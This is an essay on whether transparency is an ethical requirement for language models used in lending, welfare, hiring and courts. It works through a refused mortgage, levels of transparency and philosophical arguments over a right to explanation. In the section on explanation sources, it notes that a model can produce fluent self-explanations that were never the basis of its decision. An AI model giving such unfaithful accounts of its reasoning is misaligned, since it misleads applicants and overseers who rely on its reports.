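# Transparency as an Ethical Requirement for Language Models in Sensitive Sectors

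## What is being demanded, and of which systems

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Banks, hospitals, law firms and public agencies now use them in work that leads to decisions about people. Transparency means making such a system open to understanding. Many writers hold that it is a moral requirement wherever the decision can do serious harm. They argue that a person who is denied a loan or a treatment, or who loses a court case, should be able to learn why, and that an institution that cannot tell them should not use the model. Others answer that transparency reduces accuracy or capability, and that a correct diagnosis nobody can explain may serve a patient better than a worse one that comes with reasons. The dispute began over credit scores and medical risk models, well before language models, and much of its vocabulary comes from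 those earlier debates.

### A refused loan

A lender receives a mortgage application containing figures, such as a credit score and a debt-to-income ratio, and text, such as a letter about a year out of work. A language model processes the whole file and recommends refusal. A loan officer looks at the recommendation, agrees and signs, and the applicant asks why the lender refused.

Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, describe this division of labour as typical of mortgage lending with AI. They built a language model for it by further training Qwen3-4B, a small existing model, on public US mortgage records. Their model's F1 score, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.90, against 0.73 for the much larger GPT-5, which had no such training. The applicant's question also has legal backing in the United States, where a creditor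 who turns someone down must send a notice with the "principal reasons", as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

The reasons for a decision are easy to find in an older kind of credit model, the points-based score. The score is a weighted sum, b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, in which each x is a fact about the applicant and each b is the weight that fact carries. If the pass mark is 600 out of a possible 625, an applicant who loses 40 points for late payments and 15 for a high debt ratio scores 570 and fails. Those two deductions are the reasons, in order of size, and anyone with the scorecard can check the sum. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, trains its models by logistic regression, which produces a sum of this kind. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that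 FICO has given interpretability as a motive for this choice.

A language model has no such lines. The program splits the application into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through many layers. Each layer multiplies them by learned numbers, called parameters, and mixes information between tokens, so the numbers for "late" come to depend on "payment" and perhaps on "hospital" two sentences earlier. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. "Refuse" appears because it was more probable than "approve" at that point in the text.

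Qwen3-4B has about four billion parameters, and Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, put the large models of that year at hundreds of billions or more. No single parameter is the weight of the debt ratio. The same parameters process the debt ratio, the grammar of the applicant's letter and unrelated text such as recipes, and how much a late payment counts depends on everything else in the file. Secrecy is a separate problem. Many models are proprietary, so outsiders can only send in text and read the output. Anyone can download and inspect all of Qwen's parameters, but this would not show them why the applicant failed. Liao and Vaughan wrote that no technique gave a complete picture of the reasoning behind a language model's output, and this is still true.

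### What "why?" might mean

People usually ask for models to be "interpretable", but the word covers several different demands. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017), the classic warning about this, takes its title from an imaginary engineer who complains that doctors won't trust a cancer-detection model without an explanation. Lipton objects that hardly anyone had asked the doctors what they wanted. Some researchers called a model interpretable because it was simple, others because each parameter had an intuitive meaning, because its output moved in only one direction as an input rose, or because another technique could explain it afterwards. A model can meet one of these criteria and fail the rest. A weighted sum that predicts loan defaults is simple, but it doesn't explain what causes people to default. A human loan officer knows how jobs, debts and houses work and can talk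 about them, even though nobody can inspect the officer's brain.

Some demands for transparency can't be met by any technique. Lipton argues that if a loan applicant wants assurance that the decider understands what a loan is, no explanation method could make a conventional prediction model acceptable. Other demands are more modest than they sound. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) points out that a regulator may only need to know that a model performs equally well for two groups of people, while a physician wants an explanation of the prediction for one patient. Anyone who calls for transparency therefore has to specify what should be open and to whom.

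### Four levels of transparency

Writers often treat transparency as a single technical property, a habit that *LLM-FACETS* (2026) criticises. The loan case pulls apart at least four things.

Disclosure is the smallest of these demands. It requires the lender to tell the applicant that it used a language model. This takes almost no effort, and it at least lets the applicant know what to ask about.

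Documentation describes the whole system, including who built it, what data they used, how they tested it and where it fails. A lender can disclose the model and still have very little of this information to offer. Liao and Vaughan observe that the firm that adapts a language model is often not the firm that built it, and that builders frequently keep the training data private. Bank supervisors have left gaps too. In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised their guidance on the risks of banks' models but excluded generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

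The applicant asked for an explanation of one decision, which even excellent documentation does not contain. A test report may show that the model agrees with experienced underwriters in nine cases out of ten, but it does not explain the applicant's own case, which may be one where the model and the underwriters would disagree. The OCC has since issued a framework specifically for AI. The advocacy group Better Markets objected in November 2026 that the framework does not address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, as NJTODAY.NEWS reported in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

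Interpretability of the internals is the degree to which a person can follow how a model's workings produce its output. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, addressed this level in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A lender can send a clear letter that attributes a refusal to the debt ratio even when nobody at the lender or the firm that built the model can trace whether the ratio affected the output.

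A system can also meet the deepest level of transparency without meeting the others. If a bank keeps its scorecard secret, its model is fully interpretable, but applicants still can't find out how it scores them.

### Where an explanation can come from

A faithful explanation reports the factors that actually determined the output. Shanklin and colleagues read the US rules on credit notices as requiring this in both text and purpose, since giving a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal would defeat the point of the notice. Whether a lender can provide a faithful explanation depends a good deal on how the explanation is produced.

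An opaque model, or black box, is one whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. A post hoc explanation is an account of such a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One widely used method, SHAP, estimates how far each input pushed the score up or down. Researchers increasingly give those estimates to a language model and have it write a letter explaining the result to the applicant. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) prints one by Claude Sonnet 4.6 for an applicant in a German credit data set. The letter states that the estimated risk was 70% against a limit of 25%, that the length of the loan counted most heavily, and that a loan of nearer 18 months would improve the applicant's chances. The paper scores the letter as fully faithful, meaning that it reproduces the SHAP figures correctly. But SHAP only approximates the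 scoring model, so the figures themselves could be wrong. The risk of error grows if the language model has no such figures and must work out for itself which factors mattered. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) tests this use separately from putting existing figures into words.

In the refused mortgage, the language model made the recommendation itself, so the officer can ask it for an explanation. The reply is a self-explanation, which is a language model's own statement, in words, of why it gave an answer. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The model generates both in the same way as any other text, and Cheng and colleagues warn that a model which decides first and explains afterwards can produce fluent reasons that were never the basis of its decision. Their model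 instead writes its reasoning first, then the explanation and only then the decision, which it computes with the earlier text as input. This design is sensible, but the training rewards correct decisions and, in letters to consumers, readable and polite wording. It does not check whether the factors in the explanation were the ones that influenced the decision.

An inherently interpretable model needs neither device, because people can read the computation that makes the decision. The scorecard is the standard example. But the type of model alone does not guarantee interpretability. The strictest test in Lipton's 2016 paper requires that a person be able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A weighted sum with thousands of inputs fails this test, as does every language model of useful size.

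Other researchers draw these distinctions differently. Calderon and Reichart, for instance, class a language model's verbal explanations as built in rather than post hoc, because the model itself produces them. This classification depends only on where an explanation comes from, so an explanation classed as built in may still be false.

### Which uses are sensitive, and what the model does in them

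A use is sensitive when an output can seriously affect a person's health, liberty, livelihood or legal position. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls for a higher standard of transparency in finance, healthcare and law for much the same reason. In credit, the example is a mortgage decision. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Toronto's Vector Institute, describes a radiologist who has to weigh an AI tool's finding of cancer against clinical judgement, and an agency that may use an algorithm to decide who is eligible for public benefits. When Lipton wrote in 2016, judges were already using predictions of reoffending to help decide whom to release and whom to detain. Those predictions came from conventional statistical models, but using a language model to summarise a defendant's file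 for the same hearing would also be sensitive.

Sensitivity depends on how a model is used, not on the model itself or the sector. A bank may use the same model to recommend refusing a mortgage and to write its staff newsletter, but people are owed an explanation only of the mortgage recommendation.

The model's role also matters. A model decides when its output takes effect without anyone's agreement, advises when it gives a recommendation to a person who makes the decision, and drafts when it only prepares material for the person who will judge the case. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that banks already use AI both to score business borrowers and to draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. In practice, these roles can overlap. An officer who accepts every recommendation has left the decision to the model, even if the officer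 is formally responsible for it, and a memo that omits a repaid debt can lead to a rejection without recommending one. The demand for reasons therefore applies to advice and drafting too, though in those cases the officer can also be asked for reasons.

### The argument and the two trade-off claims

The case for transparency as a moral requirement needs four premises:

1. People affected by a sensitive decision, and the people who make it, need reasons for it to be available.
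2. Tested accuracy cannot meet that need alone.
3. The cost of transparency is tolerable.
4. Available methods really supply the reasons.

Therefore institutions should not make sensitive use of models that cannot supply them.

The reasons in the first premise are explanations of single decisions, the third of the four levels. The argument also demands interpretable internals only if nobody can trust an explanation without them. Without the second premise, a lender could answer the applicant with a test result. Such results differ in what they prove. In Cheng and colleagues' study, an output counts as "correct" if it matches what the lenders in the records had decided, so a model could score well by repeating their bad refusals along with their good ones.

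Opponents usually say that there is a trade-off, but this combines two claims. The factual claim is that more transparency reduces accuracy or capability. The moral claim is that, where the two conflict, transparency may rightly be given up for better results. Ramachandram and colleagues blur these claims when they compare a diagnostic tool that has a 2% error rate but gives no explanations with a physician who has a 15% error rate but can explain every decision. They write that most people would hesitate to trust the tool. That may be true, but the physician would make 130 more mistakes per thousand patients, and people's hesitation is not evidence that those patients would be better off. The error rates are also invented, so the example assumes the conflict that the factual claim has to prove. Ramachandram and colleagues later grant in the same white paper that interpretability and accuracy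 need not be at odds.

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as a case where no accurate model for a task is interpretable. Whether one exists therefore depends on the task and on how much accuracy counts as enough. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of the assumption that the trade-off generally holds, but many lenders act as though it does. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk, the advantage of complex models over readable ones is large enough that institutions will not give it up.

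The factual claim bears only on the third premise, and it cannot defeat that premise without the moral claim, because a real drawback may still be worth accepting. The moral claim has some support. *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the lender Affirm introduced a model in 2026 built on the transformer, the design that underlies language models. The model approved people whom the older models had declined, including some with no FICO score. If those borrowers repay, a rule that kept the older models in place would have denied them credit they deserved. A defender of the moral claim can dispute only the third premise. A bolder version also disputes the second, holding that people are owed nothing beyond good results.

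Neither claim affects the fourth premise, which can be false even if transparency requires no sacrifice. If the premise is true of scorecards but false of language models, the argument still holds, and it implies that the lender should not use the language model. If the premise were false of every kind of model, the lender would have to stop using models altogether. The sacrifice in the third premise would then be much greater, and the comparison would be with a loan officer working without a model.

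## What is owed to the person the decision is about

The case for transparency starts from the claim that people affected by a sensitive decision need reasons for it. A lender or a welfare office isn't obliged to give reasons just because most people want them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that there is a duty to give them, and writers on both sides have since started from her account.

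### From an interest to a right

Vredenburgh opens with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which police arrest Josef K., nobody can tell him the charge, and his captors execute him a year later. He couldn't have avoided arrest by following the rules, because he didn't know them, and he couldn't defend himself without knowing the charge. Her real-world example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 as part of a school reform. It scored teachers, and the scores fed into decisions about whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain the dismissals. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain.

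To turn this kind of grievance into a right, Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats rights as limits on what individuals and institutions may do at their own discretion. Such limits burden whoever has to respect them, so a proposed right must meet three conditions. The interest behind it must be weighty, widespread and under threat, and the right must protect that interest better than the alternatives would. The burden must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement. On the usual reading of Scanlon, this involves comparing individual people's complaints, so a trivial expense to each of a million customers does not add up to outweigh one person's ruin.

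The interest she has in mind is informed self-advocacy, a set of abilities to present one's interests and values to decision-makers, adapt one's conduct to their rules, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. These abilities support each other. A person has little reason to spend two years paying off debts to qualify for a mortgage if the lender may then misread the file and nobody can correct the error.

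Vredenburgh's argument covers institutions in which some people make and apply rules that others can't realistically avoid. Courts and welfare offices are the obvious cases, while a chess club is excluded because members who dislike its rules can leave. She includes private bodies that distribute goods too important to forgo, such as mortgage lenders where ordinary plans for a home or an education depend on credit. She argues that such institutions are legitimate and fair only if people can advocate for themselves. Punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to obey, and competition for a scarce good is fair only if all the competitors can find out equally well what counts. Opacity takes away these conditions, whether it comes from a neural network or an old-fashioned bureaucracy.

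People might not need explanations if evidence that something has gone wrong is enough. Vredenburgh tests this on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. Every application included a personality test. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and he had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. Learning the score was enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint with the responsible federal agency, although no employer had explained anything.

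But Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have known they had anything to complain about. Some employers check credit scores because they take them as a sign of trustworthiness, which they may well not be. An applicant who learns only that a credit score led to the rejection can't challenge that assumption, because they don't know the employer relied on it.

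The example can also support the opposite view. If one lawyer could manage with very little evidence, a society that gave everyone an advocate might need fewer explanations. The advocates would still have to learn why employers used the test before they could challenge it, but they could demand this only in suspicious cases. Vredenburgh comes close to this position on hiring, though not on credit.

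### What the lender would have to tell the applicant

Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people two kinds of explanation, both in terms of the rules that apply. A rule-based normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, or the reasons it fits the case. A rule-based causal explanation sets out what people would have to do to get the result they want.

Suppose the lender in the mortgage case refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 43% of income. The applicant earns $6,000 a month, and the file shows payments of $2,820, which is 47%. A normative explanation would give the limit, the two figures and the lender's reason for the limit, which is that borrowers above it default more often. The applicant can then contest the refusal. If the $2,820 includes $300 for a car loan they finished paying last spring, the true figure is $2,520, or 42%, and the lender should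 have approved the mortgage. If the figures are right, the applicant can still object to the rule, for instance because it treats a temporary medical debt like a permanent one.

A causal explanation helps the applicant plan by combining the lender's rule with general facts about what leads people to repay or default. The applicant might learn that this lender gives more weight to existing debt than to savings, and that households that clear short-term debts first are less likely to fall behind. Vredenburgh does not mean an account of what happened inside the model when it processed this file. She also distinguishes her proposal from the better-known idea of telling people which change to the inputs would have reversed the output, partly because people can game the inputs. A university can climb a ranking by building recreational facilities without doing much for its students' welfare, and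 a borrower can shift a debt into a relative's name without becoming any safer to lend to.

General facts about repayment don't help an applicant if the model didn't use them. If the language model marked the applicant down for clumsy wording in the letter about a year out of work, the advice on debts would be useless to them, even if it were true of borrowers in general. The explanation therefore has to include the rule the lender actually applied, which is hard to identify when the lender uses a language model.

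### Keeping the cost tolerable

Explanations are useful only if they are both true and understandable, which is difficult to achieve. A short letter from a lender may omit factors that mattered, while only experts may understand a complete one. The lender could tailor each letter to its reader. Vaassen asks for something like this in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), arguing that a right to just any explanation would not respect people's autonomy. Vredenburgh thinks full personalisation would burden decision-makers too much, since they would have to collect extra data about every applicant and record the smallest details of every decision.

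She proposes that the institution owes people only a high-level description of how inputs relate to outputs, which she calls functional transparency, a term from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. Free experts and advocates would then help people use it. Her example is an Indiana pilot scheme that automated welfare eligibility decisions. Claimants received denials that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason, which they could not act on. State senator Vi Simpson complained that people used to ring their caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing, and now had nobody to call.

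Vredenburgh gives two arguments that meeting these demands is not too burdensome. First, several legal systems already impose similar duties, including the US rule on credit refusals and a British rule that employers must give reasons for a dismissal on request. Second, computer scientists can build a simple model with explicit rules to imitate an opaque one, and check that the two agree on new cases. The institution can then use the simple model to explain decisions made with the opaque one. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accordingly counts her as a supporter of post hoc explanation, provided that the explanations become clearer as the stakes rise.

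The argument from imitation is weaker than it looks. Suppose the simple rules match the opaque model on 95 of every 100 new applications. If the lender follows the model on the other five, those applicants receive reasons that did not decide their cases. If it follows the rules instead, it loses whatever the model added. Vredenburgh accepts that simplified explanations may be somewhat inaccurate. This inaccuracy does little harm to someone who wants to know roughly how a lender decides, but it does more to someone trying to correct a mistake, because unusual cases are probably where the simple rules fail most often and where mistakes are most likely.

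She asks more of some institutions than of others. When the stakes are high and a decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave them no chance to learn how to meet the rules. When people are competing for a benefit, she would accept vaguer explanations as long as the competitors are equally well informed. She counts credit as an entitlement and considers a refusal by a single employer less serious. The social setting also matters, so correcting a loan decision is more urgent where poorer people need credit to get an education, and less urgent where lenders use many different scoring models and an applicant can try elsewhere.

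### The case that there is no such right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. They distinguish three versions of this right. The first is a right to learn why an institution made a particular decision. The second rests on public reason, roughly the idea that those who hold power must justify its use in terms that everyone subject to it could accept. The third is a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decisions. They argue that each version is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what matters than some alternative.

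The right Vredenburgh defends covers both the particular decision and the rules of the system, so all of these objections can be raised against it. It does not depend on public reason. She describes her normative explanations as less demanding than public justification, since the lender only has to state its rule and explain why it is appropriate, not give reasons that every reasonable citizen would accept.

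An applicant doesn't need an explanation if something else gives the same protection. An appeal alone would not have helped the applicant with the paid-off car loan, because a second officer would have read the same file and found the same debt. A copy of the data would have helped, because the applicant could have spotted the car loan in it without knowing how the lender reached its decision. This supports Karlan and Kugelberg's side, since many mistakes are mistakes of fact, and a right to see one's file is easier to provide than a right to reasons.

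Other mistakes lie in the reasoning. The file may correctly state that the applicant spent a year out of work, but the model may treat this as a sign of unreliability when the cause was a dying parent. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that nothing can replace an explanation in such cases, because people can't rebut reasoning they haven't seen, and data and performance figures don't include it.

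Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the fullest treatment of the objection that explanation is impossible. He adopts Vredenburgh's test that the case for a right must be strong enough to justify the burden it imposes. Taylor proposes that we explain a decision, at least in part, by naming the factors without which it would have gone the other way. Someone refused a mortgage wants to know which of these factors they can change. Taylor thinks the reasons people want from automated systems are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract.

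Even if an opaque model's decisions can't be explained, a lender that uses one still owes the applicant an explanation, because it could have used a scorecard instead. Honouring the right to an explanation means giving up whatever the opaque model did better, and how much that is varies from task to task. An applicant would have no such right only if every workable way of deciding, including human judgement, were equally opaque.

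Karlan and Kugelberg's third charge, that explanations are a poor means, is strongest for discrimination. US regulators treat it as a warning sign if a protected group's hiring rate is 80% or less of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 applicants from one group and 30 of every 100 from another, the ratio is 60%, which an audit would find immediately but a rejected applicant could not learn from a rejection letter. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) had already raised related objections to a right to explanation: it leaves individuals to challenge bad decisions by themselves, few people had ever used the existing right to request their data, and the remedy often comes too late for the person who asks. Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead, and cites impact assessments and audits of hiring software as examples of organisations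 already moving in that direction.

Vredenburgh concedes much of this. She relies on statistical patterns to detect discrimination, and her free advocates would collect complaints from many people for the same purpose. But an audit can't repair a single decision. Buijsman points out that information about a system as a whole lets people protest against that system, but an acceptable system can still wrong somebody, and that person needs a way to object.

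Karlan and Kugelberg grant that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. In other cases, their argument favours whatever best secures the relevant good, which could be an audit, an appeal or a more accurate system.

How rare errors in reasoning are depends on the system. With a scorecard, the lender settles the reasoning once for everybody, so it contains few errors and an audit may well find them. A language model that reads personal letters can make an error about one applicant that it repeats for nobody else, and no one knows how often this happens. Applicants can't tell in advance whether theirs is one of these rare cases, and Vredenburgh remarks that an appeals process is useless to people who don't know whether they should appeal.

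Rarity also matters less under her test of tolerable cost than in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If explanations add a few dollars to every mortgage, each borrower has a small complaint, while the person wrongly refused has lost a home. Scanlon's followers disagree about whether to discount a complaint by how unlikely the harm was beforehand. If it should be discounted, a one-in-ten-thousand risk of a wrongful refusal looks much less serious, and Karlan and Kugelberg's objection regains some force. Otherwise, their objection is weak wherever explanations are cheap.

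They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in social and scientific policy. This objection has some force against laws that apply only to automated decisions. It has little against Vredenburgh, who takes her opening example from a 1925 novel and whose argument applies to any institution of the relevant kind, whether or not it automates its decisions.

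### Fixed criteria and open ones

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz ask whether the interest in self-advocacy can support a general right. They argue that an explanation serves that interest only if it is reliable, meaning it tracks the truth about the decision, and verifiable, meaning someone else can check it. The second condition is easy to overlook. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a loan applicant who is told that the decision was based on a short credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. This explanation satisfies the usual requirements, yet the applicant may have no means of showing that the decision was wrong.

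Both conditions are easy to meet if an institution can set its criteria in advance. Suppose people can claim a benefit for any fortnight in which they earn less than $500. A fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and claims the benefit for the thirteen fortnights without pay. The agency's program has only the yearly total of $26,000. It divides this by 26, records an income of $1,000 for every fortnight, and issues a demand for repayment.

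The explanation "we divided your yearly income by 26" is reliable because it describes the whole calculation, and the picker can check it against payslips. Giving it is almost no burden to the agency. It doesn't reduce accuracy either, since the eligibility rule determines the correct answer and a program that departs from the rule is wrong. The figures here are invented, but Vredenburgh describes an Australian system that averaged yearly income in this way and sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or precarious work. Once public campaigns had spread word of the method, people could correct their notices without knowing how the system had handled their individual cases.

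Hiring for a new role is different. Suppose a hospital group wants someone to manage relations between its wards and its software suppliers, a job nobody there has done before. The panel draws up a score sheet with ten points for project management and ten for technical knowledge. Ahmed gets 9 and 8. Ruth, a former ward nurse, gets 5 and 6. But Ruth asks who will answer the phone when a system fails at three in the morning, and as the panel discusses this, it realises that the job will consist mostly of such nights. It now thinks Ruth is clearly the better choice.

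If the panel follows its scoring sheet, it can give Ruth a perfect explanation, 17 points against 11, but it will have hired the wrong person. If it appoints Ruth, it can tell Ahmed only that another candidate showed a better grasp of the role. That may be true, but Ahmed can't check it, and the panel members may not agree on what swayed them. They had to discover what the job required by meeting the candidates. Cordasco and Véliz argue that in situations like this, reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy. They find a structurally similar problem in AI systems. For example, a model trained on past appointments might pick up a useful pattern that nobody had put into words, and a rule that it may score only listed qualities would prevent it from using that pattern.

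Requiring thick explanations, roughly those that meet both conditions, would therefore make decisions systematically worse. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot justify a general right to them. In Vredenburgh's terms, the cost is no longer tolerable. The employer has a complaint, but so do Ruth, who would lose a job she deserved, and patients on a ward where the computers are down. Ahmed has the opposing complaint, since he can't learn much from the rejection, but he can apply elsewhere.

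Vredenburgh's earlier article contains a partial answer. For hiring, she would accept abstract explanations rather than a detailed account for every rejected candidate, plus a duty to justify the procedure once there is evidence of discrimination. She says she is neutral on the exact scope of the duty in the labour market. She also notes that where decision-makers have a lot of discretion, their rules may reveal little about who succeeds, and she falls back on general information about what tends to lead to success. This makes the right easier to honour, but it concedes the main point, because Ahmed still could not find out whether the panel treated him properly. He might learn that night-time experience helps in such jobs, which is useful for next time.

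The trade-off itself is open to some doubt. Cordasco and Véliz's argument depends on the unconstrained decision being more accurate, which is often impossible to confirm in open-ended cases. Buijsman observes that accuracy is hard to establish in social and evaluative settings. The hospital group will never see how Ahmed would have done in the job. The panel may have mistaken a liking for Ruth for a discovery about the job, and fixed criteria exist partly to restrain such likings. The argument is most secure where results later show whether the judgement was good, as when borrowers repay their loans or default.

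It also matters how many employers decide in the same way. Ahmed's complaint is mild because other hospitals will judge him afresh. If they all screened applicants with the same language model, one unexplained low score could count against him at every hospital, as the personality tests seem to have counted against Kyle Behm with one employer after another. The criteria would be no more fixed than before, but the lack of an explanation would harm Ahmed far more, and he could reasonably reject an arrangement he could neither understand nor escape.

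Where an institution owes a thick explanation, Cordasco and Véliz base the duty on legality, fairness or trust. Each could apply to Ahmed. If the law bars the hospital from considering his age, he may need its reasons to check that it obeyed. If the panel let Ruth depart from the score sheet but held him to it, he can complain of unfairness. And if he already works there and his manager promised him honest feedback, he is relying on a relationship that a stranger doesn't have. None of these claims would extend to every applicant for every job.

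### How much transparency this requires

The refused mortgage falls between the benefit claim and the new job because it involves both fixed criteria and open-ended judgment. Anyone can check whether an applicant's debt payments exceed a ceiling. Judging from a letter about a year out of work whether the applicant will repay is open-ended, and being able to do this is a large part of why a lender would use a language model at all. The boundary between the two can move, because a lender that finds a reliable pattern in its data can add it to a scorecard as a rule. There are too few similar cases to do this for new roles or unusual letters.

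When a decision has high stakes and the institution can state its criteria in advance, the affected person has a strong claim to an explanation of that decision, though not to an explanation of everything. The institution should give the rule, the facts it applied the rule to and the reason for the rule, in a form that the person or an adviser can check. Neither Karlan and Kugelberg's objections nor Cordasco and Véliz's make this too burdensome, and when the mistake is one of reasoning, no less burdensome measure would serve the same purpose. The explanation also depends on the two lower levels of transparency, since people can't question a rule or a model that they don't know exists.

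For open-ended decisions about competitive benefits, self-advocacy supports disclosing and documenting that a model took part, which considerations count in general, and how the institution checks for unfair patterns. The institution also owes the person reasons for the individual decision when there is evidence of unfairness, when one of Cordasco and Véliz's other grounds applies, or when the same opaque judgement closes off most of the person's options.

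None of this directly requires the model's internals to be interpretable. But if the only way to establish that the debt ratio decided the case is to trace it through the model, then either someone must be able to trace it or the lender must decide in another way.

Buijsman describes an arrangement of the latter kind at a health insurer. An AI system pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without its help. The system stays opaque, but every rejection is made by a person who can give reasons for it. A mortgage lender could do the same, with the language model approving clear cases and loan officers judging the rest without seeing its recommendation. The lender would then lose the model's help on the files where a letter about a year out of work might change the decision. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much better the model is than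 the officers.

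## What is owed by those who decide: officials, judges and clinicians

An official who refuses or stops someone's benefit has duties even if that person never asks why, because the official is using power that belongs to the public, and the public may want to know how it is used. Judges and doctors have similar duties. What these duties require of someone using an opaque model depends on their role and on how much of the decision the model takes over.

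### Power the public can check

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Good aims alone don't make power permissible. Those who hold it must keep within limits, apply known rules consistently and answer to somebody, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy. They also need authority, which he thinks comes from the public's authorisation, so even a dictator who always decided wisely would lack it.

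Lazar argues that both standards involve a publicity requirement, which means that reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine that power meets those standards. He imagines a town that picks 1,000 litter constables at random by computer, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. A genuine constable's order would give you a reason to obey, but this one has no way to show that she is genuine. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority.

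Lazar takes the same view of equality. He argues that an institution doesn't treat people as equals if they can't tell whether it does. This is the boldest step in the argument, since an agency could treat everyone alike in secret. Lazar replies that how people understand their social relations is part of what those relations are. Someone who rejects that reply can still accept a weaker version of the argument. A public that can't check an agency can't correct it or withdraw its authorisation, and this is reason enough for a duty to explain.

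On this account, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and to the affected individual as one member of it. An agency must therefore be able to explain its decisions when asked, but needn't attach an explanation to each one. The explanation will often cover the system as a whole, and a competent citizen must be able to follow it. This also answers the worry that people will game a system they understand. A tax authority could keep its fraud patterns from taxpayers and still explain them to a parliamentary committee in private.

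What private companies owe depends on their role. Lazar argues that a platform enforcing copyright law on the public's behalf should meet much the same standards as a public body. An ordinary company merely has the public's permission to act, and the full procedural standards may not apply to it. The mortgage lender is probably an ordinary company in this sense, so Vredenburgh's argument about self-advocacy helps the applicant more than Lazar's does.

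Opaque systems make publicity harder to achieve because they can hide the rule an agency is applying. Lazar gives the example of the Australian benefits system that averaged people's yearly income. An explanation of its decisions showed that it was using a rule it should not have been using. Opaque systems can also concentrate power. Courts in many parts of the United States have used COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that predicts reoffending, to inform decisions on pre-trial detention. Lazar observes that if the chief executive of the company that makes COMPAS told its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, the change could affect dozens of jurisdictions.

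Suppose a welfare agency uses a language model to decide who is unfit for work. By Lazar's standards, the agency would have to show which rule it told the model to apply, what evidence the model received, who approved the arrangement, and whether similar claimants get similar results. It can learn much of this without examining the model's internals. For example, it can submit the same file under two names, or reword a doctor's letter without changing its meaning, and count how often the result changes. Lazar thinks existing techniques can supply such procedural explanations. He also wants evidence that the system responds to features that matter. Tests like these are weaker evidence of that, because the agency can only test for the irrelevant features it has thought of.

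Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* argues that correct procedure is not enough. When the pandemic cancelled British school-leaving exams, the government used an algorithm to predict A-level grades from each school's past results and each pupil's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools were hurt most. The education secretary had authorised the algorithm, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground, so in Pamuk's view it passed Lazar's tests. The public turned against it after learning that the government had designed it to limit grade inflation and preserve past averages, and after learning which schools that choice disadvantaged. The head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

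Pamuk wants officials to provide what she calls a system-level justification, meaning a public defence of a system's aims, its measure of success and its effects on different groups. She thinks technical disclosure alone mostly empowers the experts who can interpret it. She and Lazar disagree less than they seem to, since he also wants explanations to reveal the value judgements in a system's design. But the A-level case shows that an agency can follow its procedures and still owe the public a defence of its aims.

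Neither account helps much when the model has misread a claimant's file. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, proposes that agencies keep the standard they already apply to human decisions. The claimant would get reasons in ordinary language, a contact and notice of the right to appeal, and the agency would remain fully responsible for the decision, however it was made. This works only if someone at the agency can answer questions about the decision, which an official who merely forwarded the model's text can't do.

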